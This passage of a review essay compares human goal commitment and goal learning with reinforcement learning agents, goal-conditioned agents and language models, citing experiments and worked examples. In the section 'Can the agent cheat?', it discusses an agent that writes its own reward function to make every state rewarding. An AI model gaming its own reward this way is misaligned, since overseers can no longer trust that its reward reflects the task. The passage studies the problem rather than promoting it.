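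A second experiment is harder to explain this way. Twenty people came to crossroads where one path led to a single restaurant and the other kept two within reach. The paths were equally good, and the planning model predicted no preference. People who had already taken four steps chose the single-restaurant path 86% of the time. In an online repetition the figure was 64%, and the preference disappeared when the researchers moved the restaurants so that both paths kept both within reach. People who came to the crossroads at the start took the single-restaurant path only 34% of the time. People seem to have kept both options open until they settled on a restaurant, and then given up the one they no longer wanted to think about.

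### Attention to the current goal

People lost more by keeping their goal in a fishing task that Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) gave to 30 participants in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*. On each trial, participants saw how much octopus, crab and fish was on offer and added one kind to a net. They earned a reward only when the net was full. A net could hold only one kind, so switching meant throwing away everything in it. The offers drifted from trial to trial and sometimes jumped, which could make it worth starting again.

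To approximate the best policy, the researchers used a program that simulated many possible future offers and picked the option likely to fill the net soonest. It switched only when the alternative was good enough to make up for losing the net's contents. Its choices matched people's better than simpler strategies did, but all 30 people switched less readily than the program did, and their reluctance grew as the net filled.

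Holton and colleagues attribute the tendency to keep a goal to selective attention. In a separate session, pictures of the three kinds of seafood flashed in random places before each choice, and participants had to click where each had been. Their answers had no effect on the offers. They located the kind they were collecting faster and more accurately than the others, and those with a larger advantage in accuracy also tended to persist more (a correlation of 0.50).

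The account also predicts that people should miss news about other goals more than news about their current one. Someone might switch out of frustration, because the current offer has dropped sharply, or out of temptation, because another offer has improved. Both had less influence on people's choices as the net filled, but temptation weakened more, because people kept watching their current goal while losing track of the alternatives.

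Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region where Mack and colleagues found compression, tracked progress towards a full net even between choices, and did so more strongly in people who persisted more. To test whether the region contributes to persistence, the researchers gave the task to 23 people with brain damage. The five with damage in this region persisted less than the other patients and filled a net in 0.76 fewer trials on average. They did no worse than healthy people of similar age. The result is striking, but it comes from only five people and doesn't show that a change in attention caused the change in persistence.

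### Momentum

Switching goals in the fishing task always destroyed progress. People may give such losses too much weight, a tendency known as the *sunk-cost* effect. In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) removed the loss by letting participants switch at any time and keep their tokens. Participants collected cat, hat and car tokens, and every complete set of seven earned them points toward a bonus. In each block of 30 rounds, one kind of token was easiest to get, and that kind changed with every new block. In an "80-20" block, for example, trying for a cat might succeed 80% of the time, and trying for a hat or a car 20%.

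Suppose a participant has five hats and one cat when such a block begins. She needs either two more hats, which will take about 10 rounds, or six more cats, which will take about 7.5 rounds. She should collect cats, and she will still have her five hats when hats become easier to get.

Aenugu and O'Doherty compared people with a *prospective agent*, a program that estimates how likely each kind of token is to appear and favours the set it can complete soonest. This standard is lenient because tokens carry over, so someone trying to complete as many sets as possible by the end would nearly always collect whatever was most plentiful, even when another set was closer to completion.

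People still fell well short of the agent. In every type of block, when the agent would not have chosen the set with the most tokens, people chose that set more often than the agent's choice. In the first experiment (44 people), they completed only slightly more sets than a program that always favoured the fullest one, and in the second (49 people) they did no better than that program. Another 67 people learned before each block how large the difference in chances would be, but not which kind was best. They did better, but still persisted too much.

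The researchers propose that people value a goal by its *momentum*, which is their progress so far multiplied by their rate of progress. Five hats out of seven at a 20% success rate gives $0.71 \times 0.2$, or about 0.14. One cat out of seven at 80% gives about 0.11, so hats have more momentum even when the participant knows the true chances.

She will usually be slow to learn them as well. In the full model, the value of a set is

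$$Q = v\,m + b$$

where $m$ is the share of the set already collected, $v$ is the learned speed of progress (not the drift rate above), and $b$ is a general liking for that set. After each round, the model updates $v$ and $b$ from the error

$$\delta = \gamma\,Q_{\text{new}} - Q_{\text{old}}$$

with $v$ changing by $\alpha\,\delta\,m$ and $b$ by $\alpha\,\delta$. The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so a round without a token produces only a small negative error. Take five hats, a speed of 0.8 left over from a good block, a $b$ of 0, a $\gamma$ of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.4. One failure lowers the value of hats from 0.57 to 0.55. With the same learning rate, the delta rule would cut the estimated chance of getting a hat from 0.80 to 0.48.

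The momentum model described people's choices best in the first three experiments, although the prospective agent also reproduced the main patterns when fitted to those choices. A fourth experiment, with 39 people, distinguished between the two models by using sets of four, six and eight tokens. Someone with two cats out of four and six cars out of eight needs two more of either to complete a set, but the cars are 75% complete and the cats only 50%. The fitted prospective agent tended to favour the smallest set, regardless of which kind of token was most plentiful. People did not show this tendency, and the momentum model again fitted their choices best.

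A simpler model, which learns which token is most plentiful and sticks with it, better described 42% of the people who knew how large the difference in chances was. That 42% also completed more sets than the rest.

### Error or sensible policy

Persistence was a mistake in these tasks. People in the token task gave up part of a bonus, and the patients who persisted less filled their nets sooner. But the tasks had many sudden reversals. When Aenugu and O'Doherty simulated versions in which the chances drifted gradually, a strategy based on momentum earned almost as much as one that looked ahead, and it didn't require working out how long each set would take. It fell behind only when the chances reversed abruptly. People may therefore be using a rule that works well in steadier conditions, though the simulations don't show that this is why they use it.

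Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, suggest that persistence also saves mental effort, protects long-term plans from passing temptations, and keeps people motivated when reward is far away. The effort saved could be large, because an agent that picks a goal and then plans only for it has much less to consider, as Gershman (2025) points out in *Subjective functions*. However, the agent may then pursue a bad goal for too long.

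Persisting with a goal would save effort, including the effort of switching. In *Investigating the Role of Representation Switching Costs in Goal Persistence Bias*, 29 people chose between competing goals, some of which shared the same rules for action. They persisted too much, and when they did switch, they preferred a goal with the same rules. This preference was stronger in people with larger switch costs. The data are preliminary and the group was small, but they link the cost of changing goals to the tendency to keep them more directly than any of the larger studies do.

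Switch costs can't fully explain why people keep their goals. Aenugu and O'Doherty's participants often returned to the fullest set after leaving it, which took an extra switch, and every model the researchers compared already allowed for a tendency to repeat choices. Sunk costs can't fully explain it either, since Holton, Niv and O'Reilly describe a study in which adults and children chose a goal before learning each goal's costs and tended to keep it although they had not yet invested anything in it.

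Memory load, which mattered in the fractal experiments, probably doesn't explain why people kept their goals here either. A restaurant or a cat is easy to keep in mind, so people had little to gain from avoiding a new goal. Memory load might matter more if the current goal followed a simple rule and the better one did not.

If people persist to save effort, they should persist less when doing so hurts their results more. They did choose the plentiful token more often when the difference in chances was larger, but they adjusted too little and fell furthest behind the prospective agent in those blocks. Limited attention fits the fishing results better. Someone who can't follow every offer should watch the one they depend on, and people remained more sensitive to a sharp drop in the offer for their own goal than to an improvement in another.

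The argument from sparse reward has the least direct support. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly give the example of a child who works hard on a tower of blocks and happily knocks it down once it is finished. The goal seems to provide its own reward along the way, much like the bonus for picking the best option in Molinaro and Collins's model. The fishing and token tasks both rewarded people only on completion, so progress may have served as a reward, but neither study compared rare and frequent rewards. A version of the token task could test this by giving part of the bonus for each token. Collecting the most plentiful kind would still be the best policy, so if people persisted less than in the original task, they had probably been treating progress as a substitute for reward.

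## How standard reinforcement learning agents handle a new goal

A standard RL program can do the carrot task without the difficulties that people have with a new goal. Suppose it keeps a table of eighteen estimates, starts each at 1/3 and learns with the delta rule. Its engineer adds one line of code that compares the feedback with the current goal and gives the program a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

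With a learning rate of 0.3 and a $\beta$ of 25, this program would make about 1.1 mistakes per image over 12 appearances, so 91% of its presses would be correct. It would do equally well in Points and Goals blocks, with one goal or four, because it is designed to receive the same ones and zeros in every case.

Molinaro and Collins found that people learned less well from fractals than from points, and less well with several goals than with one. If people could judge outcomes as easily as the program does, these differences would not appear. Forgetting and slips would lower people's accuracy in both kinds of block, but the program gives no reason to expect accuracy to differ between them.

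### What the engineer has already done

The program does so well partly because its engineer wrote the rule that compares the feedback with the goal. She also left the goal out of the state, so the program keeps one set of estimates for the carrot, whatever the goal is.

Another engineer might include the goal, since the right action often depends on it. Her program would learn about "carrot, when the goal is the purple fractal" separately from "carrot, when the goal is the blue fractal". The table shows the expected accuracy of both programs over 12 appearances of each image.

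| Pairs of pictures in the block | Goal left out of the state | Goal included in the state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 91% | 82% |
| 3 | 91% | 73% |
| 4 | 91% | 64% |
| A new pair on every trial | 91% | 33% |

The second program gets worse with more goals, even though its memory has no limit, because it has to discover the same six answers again for each goal. People can't be learning only this way, or they would have stayed at chance when the pictures changed on every trial. But someone who suspects that the goal affects which key is right might partly learn this way. More goals would then slow learning for a reason that has little to do with holding them in working memory.

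The matching rule is easy to write for the carrot task because a computer can compare two image files exactly. It is harder to write for a goal such as washing the dishes, an example from *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026), because many arrangements of a kitchen would count as success. Somebody has to write or train a more general test.

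### Recognising a goal from pixels

An agent may also have to learn what its goal looks like. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. The agents saw the maze only as a 128 by 128 pixel image. The maze program still supplied the reward of +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other move, so the agents didn't have to judge their own success. But they had to recognise the object to steer towards it.

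Each agent trained for 3 million moves per goal, whereas the volunteer can recognise a new fractal after seeing it for 1.8 seconds. The comparison is unfair to the agents, which also had to learn to see and to navigate mazes, while the volunteer already had a lifetime of visual experience. Brown and Young also fixed the amount of training in advance, so 3 million is not the minimum.

The training left open whether an agent was looking for red things, crosses or only red crosses. To find out, Brown and Young put 276 pairs of objects in new mazes, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object each agent reached first. The agents tended to follow the shape of their training goal more than its colour. Their choices were also fairly consistent. For about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object predicted which one an agent would reach first more often.

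This resembles reward function compression, except that the simpler rule may not identify the same goals as the original. An agent that looks for crosses will collect every reward in training but may still go to the wrong object later.

Brown and Young trained other agents on one goal and then on a second. These agents kept some preference for features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not share them. When the goals did share a feature, the agents learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

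A simple model explains both effects. In it, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the goal's features until they add up to a fixed level. If that level is 4 and all features count equally, training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. A red ring is then already worth 2 before the agent trains on it, so "red" and "ring" each need to rise by only 1. After this training, the red ring is worth 4, but the red cross is worth 5. In a maze with both, the agent would usually go to the red cross, its old goal.

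The full model gives some features more weight than others. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on one goal, but it also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. A version that ignored the order of the goals did nearly as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents. They trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, and every agent had the same type of network.

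Old labels also interfered with new ones for people when Molinaro and Collins swapped the labels on their fractals. But people saw the current labels at the start of every trial, while the agents could detect a change of goal only from their rewards.

### When the goal changes after training

In the carrot task, a new goal picture doesn't change the correct key, because K brings up whichever picture is the goal. Many other changes of goal require a different action. For example, someone who decides to go to the post office instead of the bakery may have to walk in the opposite direction.

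A three-by-three grid illustrates this for different agents. The agent moves one square at a time and gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal square, which ends the attempt. Each move after the first multiplies the value of the reward by a *discount factor*, $\gamma$, of 0.9. A square next to the goal is therefore worth 1, and a square two moves away is worth 0.9.

The engineer now moves the goal from the top right corner to the bottom left. The table shows each square's value before and after the change.

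| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.90 → 0.90 | 1.00 → 0.81 | Old goal → 0.73 |
| Middle | 0.81 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 1.00 → 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.73 → New goal | 0.81 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.90 |

A *model-free* agent has only its stored estimates, one for each possible move. It starts in the centre, walks to the top right corner as usual, and receives 0. With a learning rate of 0.3, its estimate for the last move falls from 1 to 0.7. Its other estimates stay the same, so they still lead it to the old goal.

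Eventually a random move may take the agent from the middle left square into the new goal. Its estimate for that move then rises from 0.66 to 0.76. But unless its earlier moves have already changed the other estimates, its estimate for moving from the same square back to the centre is still 0.81. The next time the agent is in that square, it will probably move to the centre instead of into the goal.

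A *model-based* agent also has a model of where each move leads, so it can calculate the new values without moving. It gives the two squares next to the new goal a value of 1, the squares behind them 0.9, and so on, and finishes in four rounds. This requires computation instead of new experience. The computation is quick with nine squares but soon becomes impractical in a large world.

A *goal-conditioned* agent receives the current goal as an input. If it has already practised reaching both corners, it can switch to the other set of estimates immediately. But it had to learn in advance how to reach goals that it might never have needed.

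### Values that depend on the goal

When the goal is a state $g$ instead of a picture, Gershman writes the matching rule as an *indicator*, which is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere:

$$R_g(s) = \mathbb{I}[s = g]$$

The agent's estimates now depend on the state, the action and the goal. After it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$, it updates them with

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a,g) = Q(s,a,g) + \alpha \left[ R_g(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g) - Q(s,a,g) \right]$$

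The prediction error, in square brackets, now also includes the discounted value of the best next action. If $s'$ is the goal, the attempt ends, so there is no next action.

In a table, every goal needs its own estimates, and practising one goal teaches the agent nothing about the others. Matthews and colleagues recount that Schaul and colleagues proposed in 2015 replacing the table with a single neural network that takes a description of the goal as an input. Such a network can apply what it learns about one goal to others. If it has learned how to reach the squares on either side of a goal, it may also give good estimates for reaching the goal itself.

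If all the estimates start at 0, an attempt that never reaches its goal leaves them all at 0, so the agent still learns nothing from failure. In 2017 Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced *hindsight experience replay*, which gets around this by training the agent as if the outcome it reached had been its goal.

Suppose the agent's goal is the bottom left corner of the grid. It moves right from the centre and then down, reaching the bottom right corner instead, so both moves earn 0. The program then relabels the attempt with the bottom right corner as the goal, which lets the agent start learning a route there. The second move now counts as a success, and with a learning rate of 0.3, its estimate rises from 0 to 0.3. When the program replays the attempt, the estimate for the first move also rises, to about 0.08, because that move led to a square from which the estimated reward is now above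 0.

Relabelling requires a reward function that can score any past outcome against any goal. Matthews and colleagues state this as an assumption. A program can usually reapply the function with little computation, but the volunteer would have to compare the picture on the screen with other goals from memory.

### When an agent has more goals to learn

Matthews and colleagues tested how the number of goals affects agents in Craftax, a video game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and explores dungeons. The full set had 512 goals, from standing next to a tree to making diamond tools. Agents trained on random subsets of different sizes, each for a billion moves.

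One agent used PPO, a common RL algorithm, and learned from each move only about its current goal. Its average success rate fell steadily as the number of goals grew, because it had the same amount of experience to divide among them and got less practice at each one. More goals therefore made learning harder for this agent too, even though it was given its goal and reward directly.

The researchers reduced this burden with a network that learns about all the goals from every move. In each situation, it produces estimates for every goal at once, and the game supplies the reward the move would have earned for each goal. Adding goals beyond about 150 no longer lowered the average success rate. With all 512 goals, training was only 34% slower than learning about one goal per move. Relabelling each move separately for every goal would have been 264 times slower than the new method.

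But the new network has to prepare estimates for 512 goals when the agent needs only one, and it did worse than simpler agents on some of the easy goals. Matthews and colleagues got the best results by combining this network with one that receives the current goal as an input. After a billion moves, one such agent nearly always collected a piece of wood, collected a piece of coal 57% of the time, and never made an iron pickaxe.

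Having more goals also helped agents learn to make a stone pickaxe, probably because pursuing easier goals led them to the materials and places they needed.

Even a computer could need a lot of processing to judge an outcome against every goal. Matthews and colleagues approximated this situation by updating only a random share of the goals after each move. The combined agent did about as well when it updated 60% of the goals as when it updated all of them. A person in the carrot task can't update only a share of the goals, because there is only one current goal and skipping the comparison means learning nothing from that trial.

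### Learning without a supplied reward

Some goal-conditioned agents have to work out for themselves how good an outcome is. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that receives a goal state but never a reward. The agent learns to represent each state as a list of numbers, $\psi(s)$, and each action as a list that matches those of the states the action tends to lead to. It then chooses actions whose expected outcomes are most similar to the goal.

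Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about how training shapes the lists, the agent is maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \psi(s_t) \cdot \psi(g)\right]$$

The product $\psi(s_t) \cdot \psi(g)$ is larger when the lists for the state and the goal are more similar. Similarity to the goal therefore replaces the indicator reward.

At first this reward is a poor guide, because the agent hasn't yet learned which states lie near each other, and states far from the goal may look similar to it. As the agent explores without finding the goal, the states it visits lose their similarity to the goal, which encourages the agent to look elsewhere. Once the agent finds the goal, the states along the successful route become more similar to the goal, and the agent starts to follow that route reliably.

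This agent has more in common with the volunteer than the Q-learner does, because nobody gives it a number for success. Evaluating outcomes costs it experience, whereas it seems to cost the volunteer mental effort. (Both still get their goal from someone else, unlike agents that choose their own.)

### Goals outside the training range

A goal-conditioned network has less relevant training to draw on when a new goal differs from those it trained on. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents to reach positions in one quarter of a workspace, then tested them on positions throughout it. The agents did worse than when training had covered the whole workspace. An agent whose engineers had built rotational symmetry into its network coped better, presumably because it could treat an unfamiliar direction as a rotated version of a familiar one.

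Agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded behaviour have a similar problem, since they can't practise a new goal. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) used a learned model to generate outcomes that the agent could reach by combining parts of different recordings. Training on these outcomes as extra goals significantly improved performance on unseen tasks that required such combinations.

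An agent can also learn how its actions should change when the goal changes. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026) describes a robot controller that learns this way. It succeeded on unseen goals substantially more often than competing methods in five simulated tasks and two real ones. The controller requires a compact description of the goal, and the paper leaves goals given as images or language to future work.

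These agents can handle some goals they did not see in training, but those goals are new examples of a familiar kind, such as another position in the same workspace. The volunteer can adopt a kind of goal she has never had before, because someone explains it to her in words.

### Language models and unusual rewards

Language models can also take instructions in words. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026), models did ten tasks from research on human memory and, by default, remembered almost perfectly. Asking them to imitate people's memory limits generally didn't make their results much more human. A language model should therefore have very little trouble keeping a goal available, but it won't necessarily learn from outcomes that match the goal.

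Researchers often test such learning *in context*. They leave the network unchanged, put the model's earlier attempts and rewards in the prompt, and see whether its next attempts improve. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) had models sort questions into categories and told them after each answer whether it was correct. On a set of banking questions with 77 categories, one model's accuracy rose from 6% to 72%. When the researchers reversed the feedback or left it out, models hardly improved.

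They also replaced the category names with meaningless ones such as "label5". Models still learned, but less well. On a task with 150 categories, one model's accuracy rose from about 1% to 28%. Because the feedback was ordinary, these experiments show that models can learn to use arbitrary answers, but not that they can treat an arbitrary outcome as a success.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini et al., 2025) also found that models gave better responses as the prompt filled with earlier responses and their numerical scores, and concluded that the models were doing reinforcement learning. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh et al., 2026) questioned this conclusion. On programming problems and simulated science tasks, a model improved almost as much with reversed, random or missing scores as with true ones.

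In a second test, Kwon and colleagues gave six small and mid-range models the same five earlier attempts at a programming problem and changed only the scores. In 213 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, the model did no better than it did without the earlier attempts. In another 133, it improved, but true scores helped no more than random or reversed ones. True scores gave the best result in only the remaining 14. This count may understate the effect of true scores, because it treats ties as evidence that the scores didn't matter. If a model solved a problem equally well whatever the scores, true scores had no chance to help.

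The models seem mainly to have imitated the examples they were given. Without any examples, 16% of one model's programs matched one of ten earlier attempts. When the model was given those attempts without scores, the figure rose to 34%. Adding true scores made it slightly more likely to repeat the best attempt and less likely to repeat the worst.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement with Monea and colleagues. A programming problem states what the program should do, so the model can partly judge an attempt without a score. In the sorting task, feedback is the main way to find out which category the researchers want. Monea and colleagues' best methods also used a program outside the model to remove wrong answers from the prompt based on the feedback, so the model could improve by imitating the correct answers that remained.

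The meaning of words can also compete with reward. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026, *Semantic Bandits*) had language models choose repeatedly among three options that paid 75, 50 or 25 points on average. In some runs they named the best option "Highest" and the worst "Lowest", and in others they swapped these two names. They measured *regret*, which is 0 for always choosing the best option and 1 for always choosing the worst.

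| | Regret with helpful names | Regret with swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Standard algorithm that ignores names | 0.15 | 0.15 |

These results come from runs where each option's reward never changed, so trying all three once was enough to find the best. Two of the models often stayed with the option called "Highest" instead. Warning the models that names could mislead usually helped when the names were misleading. The experiment had only ten runs per condition, but the difference for those two models is very large.

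Models also explored more when all the rewards were negative, even though the gaps between the options were the same. Austin and colleagues attribute this to what models have learned about normal reward scales from text. But a simple delta-rule learner whose estimates start at 0 would do something similar, because a negative reward makes the first option it tries look worse than the untried ones, so it switches, whereas a positive reward makes that option look better. So the effect of sign alone doesn't show that a model is responding to the meaning of a number.

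Training a network on unusual rewards can also produce surprising results. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a set of maths problems by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from two other families improved little or got worse. The review lists several competing explanations, including that the Qwen model had already seen many of the problems. Given the first 60% of a problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct the rest for 55% of the set, while a Llama model could do so for only 4%.

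*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly found that rewarding wrong answers improved Qwen3-8B but not two models from other families, and linked such gains to memorised answers. The effect of such rewards also depends on the training problems. In controlled experiments in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), random rewards on a broad range of prompts made the model's output more random and destroyed much of its ability.

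The gains from random or wrong rewards are therefore poor evidence that models learned to value something new, because the models got better at producing correct answers, which those rewards did not favour. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) came closer to testing an arbitrary goal by replacing some of the correct answers in the training data with the model's own most common wrong answers. A Llama model learned to give the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones. This suggests that a model can learn an incorrect target with little extra training, at least when it already tends to produce that target.

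Researchers did not tell the models in any of these experiments that an unusual reward now meant success. Pan and colleagues did tell people when "+0" was the goal, so their task would make a fairer test. Researchers could describe the six images and three keys in text, name "+0" as the goal in half of the blocks, and see whether the model learned as well in those blocks as in the others. They could then replace "+0" with a meaningless symbol to see how much of any difference comes from the goal being new and how much from its conflict with the usual meaning of "+0".

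### People and agents compared

| | People | Q-learner with a supplied reward | Goal-conditioned agent | Language model learning in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | They compare the outcome with a goal they remember | The engineer's rule sends a number | A supplied rule usually sends a number for each goal; some agents learn a measure of similarity instead | The model reads feedback as text in its prompt |
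| Cost of a new goal | They learn more slowly, probably in part because the goal takes up working memory | None if the right actions stay the same; otherwise the agent must relearn its values | Small if the agent has practised the goal; success often falls outside the training range | Remembering the goal costs little, but familiar meanings can override rewards |
| Effect of more goals | They learn less well, unless a simple rule covers the goals | None in the carrot task if the state leaves out the goal | Average success falls if each move teaches the agent about only one goal; learning about all goals at once can prevent much of this | These studies did not vary the number of goals |
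| Effect of practice | The cost shrinks when the goal stays the same | Choices improve, but reading the reward was free from the start | The agent reaches practised goals more often, but old preferences can survive retraining | More examples can improve answers, sometimes even when the rewards are wrong |

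## Agents that set their own reward functions

In almost every experiment so far, an experimenter or engineer supplied the goal, for example by labelling a fractal or marking a square on a grid. Outside the laboratory, people also make up their own goals. Gershman cites examples from the Guinness Book of World Records, including a man who visited 46,495 pubs and another who cleaned three office windows in 9.14 seconds. A goal-conditioned agent could pursue such goals if it received them as inputs, but something would first have to choose them.

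### Choosing a goal as a decision

Gershman treats the choice of goal as a second decision problem above the task. In the lower problem, the agent learns how to reach a fixed goal. In the upper problem, each action is the choice of a goal, and the value of that choice depends on the agent itself, including what it already knows. He calls the quantity the agent maximises in the upper problem a *subjective function* because two agents in the same world can score the same goal differently.

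An agent that simply chose the goal with the highest expected reward would keep picking the nearest one it could reach. If the volunteer in the carrot task chose this way, she might adopt the goal of seeing a carrot while one was already on the screen. Gershman proposes that the agent should instead maximise *expected prediction error*, the discounted sum of the prediction errors it will meet while pursuing the goal:

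$$U_g = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \delta_t\right], \qquad \delta_t = R_g(s_t) + \gamma \hat{V}_g(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}_g(s_t)$$

Here $\hat{V}_g$ is the agent's current estimate of how much reward to expect. Every estimate after the first appears twice in the sum, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these estimates cancel out. What remains is the true expected reward minus the agent's first estimate of it:

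$$U_g = V_g - \hat{V}_g$$

(The cancellation requires the estimates to stay still while the agent adds up the errors, although in practice each error would change them a little.)

| Goal | True value | Current estimate | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising, before practice | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| The same goal, after practice | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Easy and familiar | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Impossible, and the agent knows it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
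| Overrated | 0.4 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

Practice doesn't change the first goal's value, but the agent no longer pursues it and moves on to something else. Gershman also allows a mixture, $\alpha V_g + (1-\alpha) U_g$, so that an agent with little left to learn still prefers good outcomes. With an $\alpha$ of 0.2, the first goal's score would fall from 0.56 to 0.16 instead of to 0.

The agent doesn't know $V_g$. If it did, it could correct its estimate at once and there would be no gap. It therefore has to forecast its own errors, perhaps from experience with similar goals. Gershman cites a 2025 algorithm by Parker and Sheppard that learns to estimate the expected error of each action, but he doesn't specify how to forecast errors for a kind of goal the agent has never tried. He says the framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm, and he leaves simulations to future work.

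### Can the agent cheat?

Gershman sets five criteria for a good subjective function. It should lead the agent to many goals instead of cycling through a few, and do so efficiently, by favouring goals within reach and dropping them once achieved. It should reuse computations the agent already makes, as expected prediction error does. It should not depend on arbitrary design choices, such as whether hunger counts as part of the state.

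The remaining criterion is that the agent should find it hard to deceive itself. An agent that writes its own reward function could make everything rewarding. Suppose it gives itself a reward of 1 in every state and has a discount factor of 0.9. The true value of every state is then $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, and an agent that maximised value would have no reason to do anything else. If the agent maximises expected prediction error instead, this reward function stops being attractive once its value estimates also reach 10, because the expected error is then zero. Gershman adds that the agent could keep its errors large by learning slowly, but it would then earn less reward.

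This works better in the long run than at the start. While the estimates are still 0, making everything rewarding has a pull of 10, far more than any goal in the table. An agent that could also choose the size of its rewards might raise them from 1 to 2 once making everything rewarding stopped working. Allowing only a reward of 1 in a single goal state limits the problem, but Gershman intends the framework to cover richer reward functions too. He suggests that evolution deals with the problem in living things, since an animal that enjoyed falling off cliffs wouldn't survive for long. An artificial agent would need some other outside check.

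### Do people choose goals this way?

Much of the human evidence that Gershman cites is about how people feel about outcomes. Lottery winners are not generally happier than other people. People often prefer payments that rise over time, even when the total is lower. In a gambling task, people's recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy they said they were at that moment. These findings fit the idea that people are drawn to doing better than expected, but none of them involved people choosing a goal.

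In experiments on children's play, Chu and Schulz attached pencils to a wall, some within easy reach and others high enough that four- and five-year-olds had to jump. Most children told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, but those invited to play a game to get one tended to jump for a high one. In another experiment, children told to get some stickers walked straight to them, while most of those told to play followed a spiral on the floor.

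Gershman suggests that children choose the harder way because its results are less predictable and they learn about their abilities from them. They may also just enjoy jumping. To test his explanation, researchers would have to measure how well each child expected to do and check whether children lost interest in a jump once they could predict the result.

The theory is also flexible enough to fit opposite findings. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate the risk and avoid genetic testing. Pigeons gave up half their food for an option where a coloured light signalled in advance whether food was coming. Gershman's explanation is that the people's estimates are too optimistic, so news is likely to disappoint them, while the pigeons' estimates are too pessimistic. Without a separate measure of what the person or pigeon expects, either behaviour would count as support for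 the theory.

His theory doesn't include the demand on working memory that Molinaro and Collins studied. If the gap between true and estimated value were the same, the agent would be equally willing to adopt four unrelated fractals as goals or a single purple one. One could subtract a memory penalty from each goal's pull. The agent would then choose a goal with a pull of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.1 over one with a pull of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.3, and people would favour goals that are easy to remember. Molinaro and Collins propose in their review that people weigh benefits and drawbacks before committing to a goal, but they don't say how to measure the burden of keeping it in mind.

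### Following learning progress

An agent can choose goals without guessing their true value by tracking how its performance has recently changed. *Learning progress* is the rate at which an agent's errors are falling. An agent that can work on a familiar puzzle, work on a new puzzle or guess the result of a coin toss will probably make the most learning progress on the new puzzle, because it has little left to learn about the familiar one and can't get better at guessing the coin toss.

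| Activity | Earlier errors | Recent errors | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzle | 5% | 5% | 0 points |
| New puzzle | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

An agent rewarded for success would keep solving a puzzle it already knows, and one rewarded for surprise would keep guessing coin tosses, because it can never learn to predict them. An agent rewarded for learning progress would work on a new puzzle until its performance stopped improving, then move on.

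Gershman describes an agent that Oudeyer and colleagues built on this principle in 2007. It went to states where it expected the squared error of its predictions to fall, which kept it from getting stuck in places where events were random. Schembri and colleagues applied a similar idea to skills the same year. Their agent had several "experts", each learning its own way of acting, and a selector that put one in control. During a "childhood" phase, the selector's reward was the prediction error of the expert it had chosen, so it came to favour experts that were likely to improve.

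Children seem to do something similar. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), 102 four-year-olds played a touchscreen game in which they guessed where characters were hiding. Each character followed a pattern with some randomness, and children could switch characters at any time. They tended to choose characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. Children who were more interested in progress also learned better, although this correlation doesn't show which caused the other.

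The preference for novelty may be important. A child has no record of progress on an activity they have never tried, so a learner who followed progress alone would have no reason to start it.

Older participants gave similar results. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people stayed longer in an environment while they were learning more from it. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) also found evidence that people use learning progress when they are free to choose what to work on. They point out that using learning progress stops people from wasting effort on things they can't learn, while still encouraging them to try difficult things that they can.

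Researchers disagree about how an agent should respond when its performance falls. Suppose its success rate at a puzzle drops from 90% to 60% because the puzzle has changed. Its learning progress is then −30 points, which would drive it away from the puzzle just when it has something new to learn. If only the size of the change counted, the puzzle would attract it. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for counting only the size. Gershman prefers to keep the sign for his own measure, because an agent attracted to bad surprises as well as good ones could spend much of its time in unpleasant situations. The two positions are compatible, since a fall in skill is not the same as a disappointing reward.

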